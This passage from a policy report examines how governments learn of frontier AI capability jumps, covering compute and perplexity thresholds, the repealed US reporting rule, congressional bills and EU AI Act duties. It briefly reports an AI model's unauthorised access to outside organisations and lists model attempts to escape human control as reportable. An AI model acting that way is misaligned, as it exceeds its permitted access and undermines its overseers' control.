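Supporters of thresholds know that compute is a poor measure of danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds* argues that the main reason to use it is that it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance, though imperfectly, so that regulators can look more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise treats initial filtering as one of the main functions of a threshold. A filter can tolerate false alarms because, when a harmless model crosses the threshold, the developer only has to fill in a form and an official only has to spend an afternoon reading it.

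The argument is less convincing for models the filter misses, because nobody will look more closely at a model that never triggers a report. California's legislature knowingly accepted some of this risk. It found in SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may warrant further legislation. The Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, and at sixfold a year even a prompt amendment would be somewhat out of date.

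One alternative is "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for better algorithms. If methods are six times as efficient as in a reference year, a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations counts as 1.2 × 10^26. But it is hard to agree on the adjustment. After two years, the rate from Ho and colleagues gives a factor of 36, while the rate implied by Patel and Han's small experiments gives about 3.5. These factors differ about tenfold, as do the European and Californian thresholds.

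A spending threshold is easier to audit than a compute threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a threshold of about $140 million would match 10^26 operations. But it would become outdated faster if chips also got cheaper.

Triggers can also apply to companies rather than training runs. California already does this in part by placing extra duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, posted by the California Attorney General, would use more measures of size, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company would also need to control systems above a capability threshold that a new commission would set, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

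Company-level triggers fit Anthropic's figures better. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A company could spread an enormous amount of compute over many runs, none of them above 10^26, and an annual figure for research spending would capture the total. These triggers would give the government a list of companies, but wouldn't show when one of them had made a breakthrough. The list would also miss a small firm with a clever method. California's latest recommendations avoid that gap by proposing baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

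### Perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring what training compute achieves. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how far off the predictions are, and perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a November 2026 post in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and argued for perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough.

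Perplexity has advantages as an early signal, whatever its merits as a limit. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a maximum the way benchmark scores do. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations leaves out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An official who received the figures as they came in could have noticed the change within a few models. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that OpenAI admits the test text was small.

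Anthropic's figures, as reported by 凤凰网, suggest that a government could get some advance notice this way. In August 2026 the company had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which it released later. Officials who had seen the August figure would have known that a base model of this quality existed before customers could use one. By September another internal model had scored 181.8 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, above Fable 5.2's 179.4.

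Perplexity fails badly when progress comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index were very different:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger set at 0.89 would have produced a report on GPT-4.5 but not on o3, the strongest of the four models. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Officials who relied on perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

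Comparing companies is also difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different text (OpenAI uses its own code), so Anthropic's recent losses of around 0.24 don't show that it is ahead of OpenAI, whose losses are above 0.7. A government testing body could keep a secret text and have every developer run it, though the body would still have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

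Kaplan worries that developers could easily manipulate the measure once it carried consequences. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company could make its loss look worse, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining, without harming the finished product. This is a serious objection to a binding limit, but companies would have much less reason to tamper with a confidential figure sent to a testing body with no limit attached. Kaplan, too, would keep loss as an early-warning tool alongside tests of finished models. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show officials which skills to worry about, since nobody has worked out in advance which abilities appear at which level of loss.

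## The US federal reporting requirement and its repeal in 2025

The US federal government tied a reporting requirement to training compute almost two years before California did. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the most capable models. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. By then the department had sent out one compulsory survey and officials had received some information, but the department hadn't finalized its proposed rule for quarterly reports.

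### What section 4.2 required

The reporting requirement in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many subjects, and perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. Safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt a company.

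Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order also set compute thresholds to apply until the Commerce Secretary wrote better criteria. The threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A run of 10^23 operations takes about 42 minutes on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. A group with 1,000 chips could finish one in three days, so the lower threshold could have covered university laboratories and small biotech firms as well as the big developers.

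Companies above a threshold had to describe their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. Until a federal standards agency issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests, so they only had to report results they already had.

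Anyone who acquired or owned a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order also required Commerce to propose regulations under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. Those reports would have given officials a rare view of foreign developers, but only those that rented American hardware.

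### A law for military supply

Biden used the Defense Production Act to compel private companies to report. The 1950 law is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence needs. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, has long used this power to survey defence suppliers.

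The Bureau explained how AI fitted this purpose in its draft rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). It said that makers of military equipment, sensors and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building powerful models and whether those models were reliable and well guarded. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that the reports might have led to government funding for particular kinds of model. The Bureau wanted the results of dangerous-capability tests because, if adversaries could use a model to develop weapons, officials might need to invest in the defence industry to counter them.

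Some Republicans in Congress called this a flawed use of the Act, according to Robusto's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their objection is understandable, because a duty to disclose biological weapons tests looks more like safety regulation than like a survey of suppliers, and Congress hadn't passed a law to regulate AI safety. But the Act defines national defence to include homeland security, and its power to demand information is very broad. The Bureau's position seems strong for a single survey and weaker for quarterly reports with no end date. Since the rule never took effect, no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

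### One survey and a draft rule

The White House announced on 29 January 2024, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" with Commerce. The requirement apparently took the form of a compulsory survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued three days earlier to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The Bureau later called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

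By October 2024, companies had told Commerce about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large clusters, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The announcement gives no names, numbers or findings, and the Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to disclose such information. The companies probably had few finished models to report, since the Bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The draft rule would have required companies that had completed the survey to report any changes since then, which suggests that the Bureau hadn't been collecting regular updates.

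Under the draft rule, a company would have had to email the Bureau on fixed dates in January, April, July and October if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The same would apply to a company acquiring a cluster above the capacity threshold. The Bureau would then send questions on the subjects in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven to answer any request for clarification. A company that stopped such activities would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The Bureau planned a separate survey for biological models.

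The Bureau wanted the quarterly schedule to give officials timely information without overburdening companies, but the schedule works better for reporting construction plans than unexpected developments. The draft set no deadline for the Bureau to send its questions and did not require companies to report a dangerous discovery between the quarterly dates.

Robusto reports that the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version of the rule. It was still missing from the federal regulations on 20 July 2026. The draft would have added a section 702.7 to the rules on industrial surveys, but on that date those rules still ended at section 702.6 in eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

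### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The same day, he froze all pending regulations, including the Bureau's draft.

A follow-up order that week, published in the Federal Register (2025), required Trump's advisers to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The follow-up order does not specifically address reports from AI developers.

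| Measure | Before 20 January 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Order to Commerce to require reports from developers and cluster owners | In force, used for one known survey | Revoked |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Draft | Frozen, never made final |
| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Draft | Frozen |
| Bureau's general rules for compulsory industrial surveys | In force | Still in force in July 2026 |
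| Government testing agreements | Voluntary, with two developers | Continued, with more developers added |

The repeal in January 2025 ended the presidential instruction to keep asking developers about their training plans and test results. It also ended the prospect of a standing procedure, with fixed dates and deadlines, for getting answers. Since then, the obstacle to asking has been policy more than law. A Commerce Secretary could probably send AI companies another compulsory survey without new legislation, provided Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force.

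The voluntary agreements survived because Commerce had created the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, under powers that predated Biden's order. Robusto still expected the institute to face intense scrutiny once the order was gone. In May 2026, the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing gives officials direct experience of a model, which a written answer can't. But the agreements cover only the companies that sign them and don't oblige other developers to disclose what they plan to train next year.

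### If the rule had been in force for Mythos

Whether the rule would have warned officials about Claude Mythos Preview depends first on the model's training compute, which Anthropic hasn't published. Some 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and Mythos may be one of them.

Suppose Mythos was above the threshold. The dates of its training and tests are assumptions here, as is a Bureau that always sends its questions on the day it receives a notice:

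| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Anthropic gives notice of a large run planned for November |
| 14 November 2025 | Answers due on training plans and security |
| 15 January 2026 | Next quarterly notice |
| 14 February 2026 | Answers due, with results from early versions at most |
| Late February 2026 | Anthropic's tests reveal the hacking skill |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model |
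| 15 April 2026 | Next quarterly notice |
| 15 May 2026 | Answers due, including the February results |

Officials would have known for almost six months that a very large model was coming. They could have used that time to arrange access for government testers, or telephoned Anthropic in March. But the written test results that mattered might have arrived 38 days after the public announcement. If Anthropic had run the same tests in early February, the results would have been due by February 14, more than seven weeks before the announcement. An alert official could also have shortened the delay by sending a clarifying question in early March, with a reply due in seven days. But a company might have objected that a request for new test results went beyond clarification.

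The notice of the run could also have come after the run had finished. If Anthropic had decided on 16 October to start a 29-day run immediately, the run would have finished in mid-November, two months before the next notice was due. Frontier companies usually plan their largest runs further ahead than that, so this would probably be rare.

If Mythos's training used fewer than 10^26 operations, it wouldn't have triggered a notice. The Bureau might still have heard about Mythos, because under the draft, a company that reported one large run or cluster would also have to answer questions about its dual-use foundation models in general. The definition of those models contains no compute figure, and a model that could find and exploit software flaws fits that definition well. The Bureau could therefore have learned about Mythos through a different, larger Anthropic project, but a company whose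 runs and clusters all stayed below the thresholds would have reported nothing.

Both cases assume that the Bureau would have adopted its draft unchanged and never lowered the threshold. Biden's order directed Commerce to update the criteria regularly, and a department that did this well might have caught Mythos in either case. Under the rule, the government would most likely have had an early hint that something large was coming but learned only late what it could do.

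### Was the repeal a mistake?

Trump's stated reason for the repeal was that Biden's AI policies were barriers to innovation and that the country needed to keep its lead. The reporting duty was a small barrier by the Bureau's own estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one employee's time. A critic quoted in ITPro's *The US government wants big tech to prove how secure its AI* worried that smaller companies would struggle with the regulatory burden. But the Bureau described every company above its thresholds as a well-resourced technology company, so this concern applies better to the biological threshold, which the draft deferred.

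A better argument for repeal is that the information had little value. Almost no model exceeded the threshold in 2024, and the argument has become stronger since then because fixed thresholds have become less useful.

Another argument against the requirement is that it would have created a file valuable to foreign intelligence services, showing where each large cluster was, what each company planned to train, and how it guarded its weights. The Bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but its draft had companies send the quarterly notices by email. This risk is more a reason to build a secure system than to collect nothing.

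Supporters of reporting also criticized the draft. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with large-scale risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) recommended broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees, and a chip registry. Employees could have used the channel to report a capability jump without waiting for the company's next quarterly filing.

The Bureau had argued almost the reverse of Trump's case on competition with China. It wanted to know what American companies were building so that defence suppliers could use the best models and guard them from theft. The government can't buy, protect or prepare for a model it doesn't know about. The administration has since moved some way towards this view, with the 2026 testing agreements and a June 2026 executive order on voluntary access to new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in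 the June order resemble those in the order Trump revoked.

The case against the repeal seems stronger, mainly because the reporting duty imposed so little burden. A better threshold and a duty to report discoveries promptly would have answered most of the criticism that the information was weak. Trump could also have kept section 4.2 and dropped the rest of the order, much of which had nothing to do with frontier models. Robusto judged in January 2025 that the repeal's immediate impact was limited, and this was right for reporting. The harm came later, when models far stronger than those of 2024 appeared and the government had no regular legal channel for learning about them.

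### Bills in Congress

In June 2026, 17 months after the repeal, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) to create a new reporting channel. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, the country had no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong. The bill's reporting trigger differs from the one in the Bureau's draft. The Commerce Secretary would use "capability or other thresholds" to decide which models and developers to cover, and a covered developer would have seven days to report once it knew or reasonably believed that something reportable had occurred.

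Despite the bill's name, developers would have to report some matters even if no accident had occurred. Reportable matters would include capabilities that could seriously help someone attack important software or develop weapons, theft of weights, attempts by a model to escape human control, and near misses that ended well only by luck. For imminent or ongoing risks, the Secretary would have to require faster reports and pass them to ten congressional leaders within 48 hours. Penalties could reach $2 million per violation, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

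Under Moran's bill, officials couldn't use a company's report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could use the report to prevent or reduce a danger to the public. Companies would have less reason to fear being candid, but regulators would be unable to act on some of what they learn.

In the Halden example, a seven-day deadline would cut the time the company took to tell the government from 18 days to seven, and senior officials would understand the danger on 19 April instead of 30 April. In the case where an intruder steals the weights, 19 April is still three days after the attacks begin.

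The bill also wouldn't require notice of planned training. Like section 4.2, it wouldn't require developers to test for dangerous skills. Its trigger for automated AI research covers only models that show this ability "when unprompted". Research agents mostly work on tasks that employees give them, so a company reading the clause literally could leave out much of the relevant evidence.

Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, has one sponsor, and its last recorded action is referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Moran kept it separate from a broader AI draft, hoping for faster, bipartisan support, PYMNTS reports.

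The broader draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. According to Obernolte's office, it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and would set a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, notes that the sponsors cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days in the earlier draft to 72 hours, and that three of the four triggers for a report don't require harm. The bill would also create a public federal registry of large frontier developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

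In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another group of senators was discussing whether to let the Commerce Secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This would restore a power to request information from developers, but with a focus on safeguards instead of training plans. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

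That same day, a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would have made government review of advanced models mandatory. Warner promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One senator's objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a formal vote, so the defeat doesn't show how many senators opposed it. The bigger problem for all these bills is that this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't passed by then.

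## Notification and incident duties under the EU AI Act

Congress is debating whether to create a reporting duty, but the EU AI Act has imposed one since 2 August 2025. Companies must notify the European Commission of their systemic-risk models, the Act's highest category of general-purpose AI, and report serious incidents. American developers have the same duties if they offer their models in the EU. The first notice can reach the Commission before training starts, but it contains little more than an estimate of training compute. The Commission learns most of what it knows about a model's abilities around the time the model goes on sale.

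### The 10^25 presumption

Article 51 defines a systemic-risk model mainly by its "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Like Biden's order, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the required level of capability will change as the best models improve.

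A model trained with less compute can also meet the definition if it is capable enough. But in the Commission's reading, a model's original developer must for now send a notice only if the model crosses the compute threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks. Until it does, a developer that uses efficient methods to train a frontier model with 9 × 10^24 operations has no duty to announce it.

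### Two weeks' notice

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that it will. The second case should be the usual one, since the guidelines expect developers to estimate total compute before starting a large training run. If a company settled its plans six weeks before a 29-day run, its notice would be due four weeks before the run began and 57 days before it ended. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep counting compute and notify the Commission if the estimate later reaches the threshold.

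The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer calculated it. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The developer doesn't have to include the model's expected capabilities, possible sale date, or early test results. The Commerce Department's abandoned draft would have been slower but would at least have led to questions about test results.

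A company also has to submit only one such notice per model, and the Commission defines "model" broadly. Everything a developer does after the main training run counts as further development of the same model. If a company notified the Commission of a training run in January and the model gained expert hacking ability through extra training in August, Article 52 apparently wouldn't require a second notice. An outside company that modifies the model takes on its own duties only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute, or 8 × 10^24 operations for the model in this example. Gains from better tools or longer reasoning don't count towards that figure.

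### Rebuttal and designation

The Commission expects a developer's notice to include information about capabilities only if the developer argues that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. In that case, the developer should include actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, training techniques and expected use of tools. As a result, the Commission gets the most information at this stage about models whose developers think they pose no systemic risk, while a developer expecting a large jump in capability has no reason to make that argument and can leave its forecasts out.

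The developer has to prove its case, and planned safeguards don't count as proof. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. They end if the Commission accepts the argument, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. If a company fails to send a required notice, the Commission can designate the model and fine the company. When the Commission bases a designation on its own assessment of a model's capability or impact, the company can ask for a reassessment six months later. These powers allow the Commission to designate a strong model that used little compute, but if the model is deployed internally, the company or one of its employees would first have to tell officials that it exists.

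### Reports on the model itself

Information about capabilities comes mainly through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to give the AI Office two documents, one of which is a framework for managing risk. A company must complete the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. In it, the company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. This is the closest thing in the EU rules to a forecast of a capability jump. The estimate may be a range of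 dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must give its reasons. But companies define the risk tiers themselves. They also normally have to reassess the framework only once a year, so the estimate available to the AI Office may be many months old.

The other document, the Model Report, covers a single model in far more detail. It describes the model's capabilities and gives every test result relevant to systemic risk. It also explains how testers elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A competent official could use these to spot a weak test, such as one whose harness kept discarding the model's reasoning. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ in capability.

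The Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company sends an interim version. If a company uses a model internally for six months before putting it on the market, the report may arrive more than six months after T0. Later reports can come sooner after a capability change, because a signatory must update its report within a reasonable time if new training, tools or extra computing materially change what the model can do. It must also normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

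### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the wording reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* page. The Code turns this into deadlines that depend on the kind of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
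| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. That report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company has done about it. An analysis of the cause can follow. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

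These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but they apply only after something has gone wrong. Halden, the invented company from the earlier example, discovers on 22 March that its model can break into water plants. Nobody has been harmed, so Halden has no incident to report. If an intruder copies the weights and Halden notices on 1 April, it must report the theft by 6 April, three days before it briefed officials in the original example and ten days before the attacks begin. Halden would have to describe the theft and name the model. The Code doesn't specifically call for an account of what a stolen model can do, but it does call for the company's recommendations to authorities, and a responsible company would mention the water plants there.

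A near miss doesn't count as a serious incident either. It can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, but not within a fixed number of days.

### Models outside the rules

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. In its guidelines, the Commission nevertheless treats the main training run as the start of a model's life and expects developers to manage its risks from then on. The two positions are compatible if a company intends to sell the model it is training, because the duties then apply to the future product. A company that says it has no plans to sell a model has a much stronger argument for reporting nothing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

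A model used only inside a company can still fall under the Act. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's European products might qualify, but one that only designs experiments for the next model probably wouldn't, even though officials would very much want to know about it.

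A company can also keep its model out of Europe. If it clearly excludes the EU market and another firm builds the model into a product sold there anyway, the Commission treats the second firm as the provider. That firm would have to answer questions about a model it didn't train. Freely downloadable models pose a different problem. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still get the model's weights.

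Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For commercial models, signatories may redact a Model Report where national security laws require it. If the US government classified a finding about a model's hacking skills, the AI Office could receive a report with that finding blacked out.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and order companies to reduce risks or recall a model (Article 93). It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market in August 2025 comply.

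Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That fits the Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, but a developer could dispute its power to evaluate a model still in the laboratory. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, so it no longer depends entirely on what management chooses to report.

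The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change the notification duty; the Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 marks no changes in Article 52. The amendments mostly concern other parts of the law, and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The incidents were the Hugging Face attack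 and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of cybersecurity breach that a signatory must report within five days, but the models involved were unreleased, so OpenAI could invoke the exclusion for research. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. As a member of parliament, he may not know what OpenAI had told the AI Office in confidence. But if the EU did learn of the attack that way, incident reporting failed in its first prominent case.

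### Five months to test Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test of whether the EU would hear of a capability jump, because Anthropic announced the jump. If Anthropic trained the model with more than 10^25 operations and planned to sell it in Europe, the Commission should have received a notice before 7 April 2026. These notices are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it received one. The notice also needn't have mentioned the model's hacking ability.

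| Date in 2026 | Event | What the Commission had |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Anthropic's public documents, and perhaps a compute notice |
| Mid-April | AISI publishes its tests | AISI's results and a general dialogue with Anthropic |
| 6 May | AI Office director speaks to Parliament | Its own analysis, without access to the model |
| 28 May | Officials due in San Francisco to meet Anthropic | A chance to ask about the model directly |
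| June | Anthropic agrees in principle to give access | An invitation for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| 1 July | Commission says the invitation hasn't led to access | The same invitation |
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin | A legal right to demand information and access |
| 10 September | Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 | A model that its own agency can test |

In April, European officials knew little about Claude Mythos beyond what was public. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that of eight national cybersecurity agencies surveyed by Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. It had learned something about how Mythos worked but hadn't tested it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code but wouldn't say whether those talks covered Mythos. Britain's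 AISI had already run its own tests, and the US government had access to the preview.

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos on the market. A release would have triggered binding duties, including the Model Report. The Commission might have argued that Mythos was on the market, since its guidelines count supplying a model for use in the EU, even for free, as placing it on the market. Anthropic's twelve named launch partners were American companies, but some have large European operations, and Anthropic didn't name about 40 others. The argument would have made little practical difference in April, because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the duties.

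The Commission says it has repeatedly sought access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told Parliament on 6 May that discussions with Anthropic had not yielded access, according to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission would ensure it got access if needed once its enforcement powers began. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials were due to travel to California at the end of May to learn more about the model and ask for access. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had not "concretely materialized" after a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

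Anthropic said publicly that the model's hacking skills made a wide release too dangerous, so it gave defenders access first. It declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing in May because of the short notice. By June it had agreed in principle to give ENISA access, two months before the Commission could have compelled it to. In mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the order cut ENISA off, while some early users, including the companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the preview.

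Both accounts can be true, but together they still leave much of the delay unexplained. ENISA's access was confirmed 156 days after the announcement. About two months passed before Anthropic agreed to anything, and another ten weeks passed after the American restrictions ended on 1 July. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers or the political pressure secured the access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) gives a shorter delay because it counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners in June, since ENISA received that model and not the April preview. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026), Anthropic also had a Mythos 5.1 by the time ENISA got access, but ENISA couldn't use it for the time being.

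The Commission knew about the jump during those months. By 6 May, Sioli was describing "leaping capabilities in cyber" and warning that other models would soon have them. Her office could have learned that much from Anthropic's published results and AISI's tests. But without access, European officials couldn't check the claims themselves or find out which of their own systems were vulnerable. The Commission reached T2 no later than 7 April and a broad version of T3 within a month, but it depended on a company's choice to publish and on another government's testers.

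### A week to test GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The new enforcement powers may not explain this, because OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to an earlier hacking-capable model in May, when nobody could compel it to. GPT-6 Astra was also a public release, so OpenAI had less reason to keep it from a government agency and owed the AI Office a Model Report. The two cases differ in too many ways to tell how much the law contributed.

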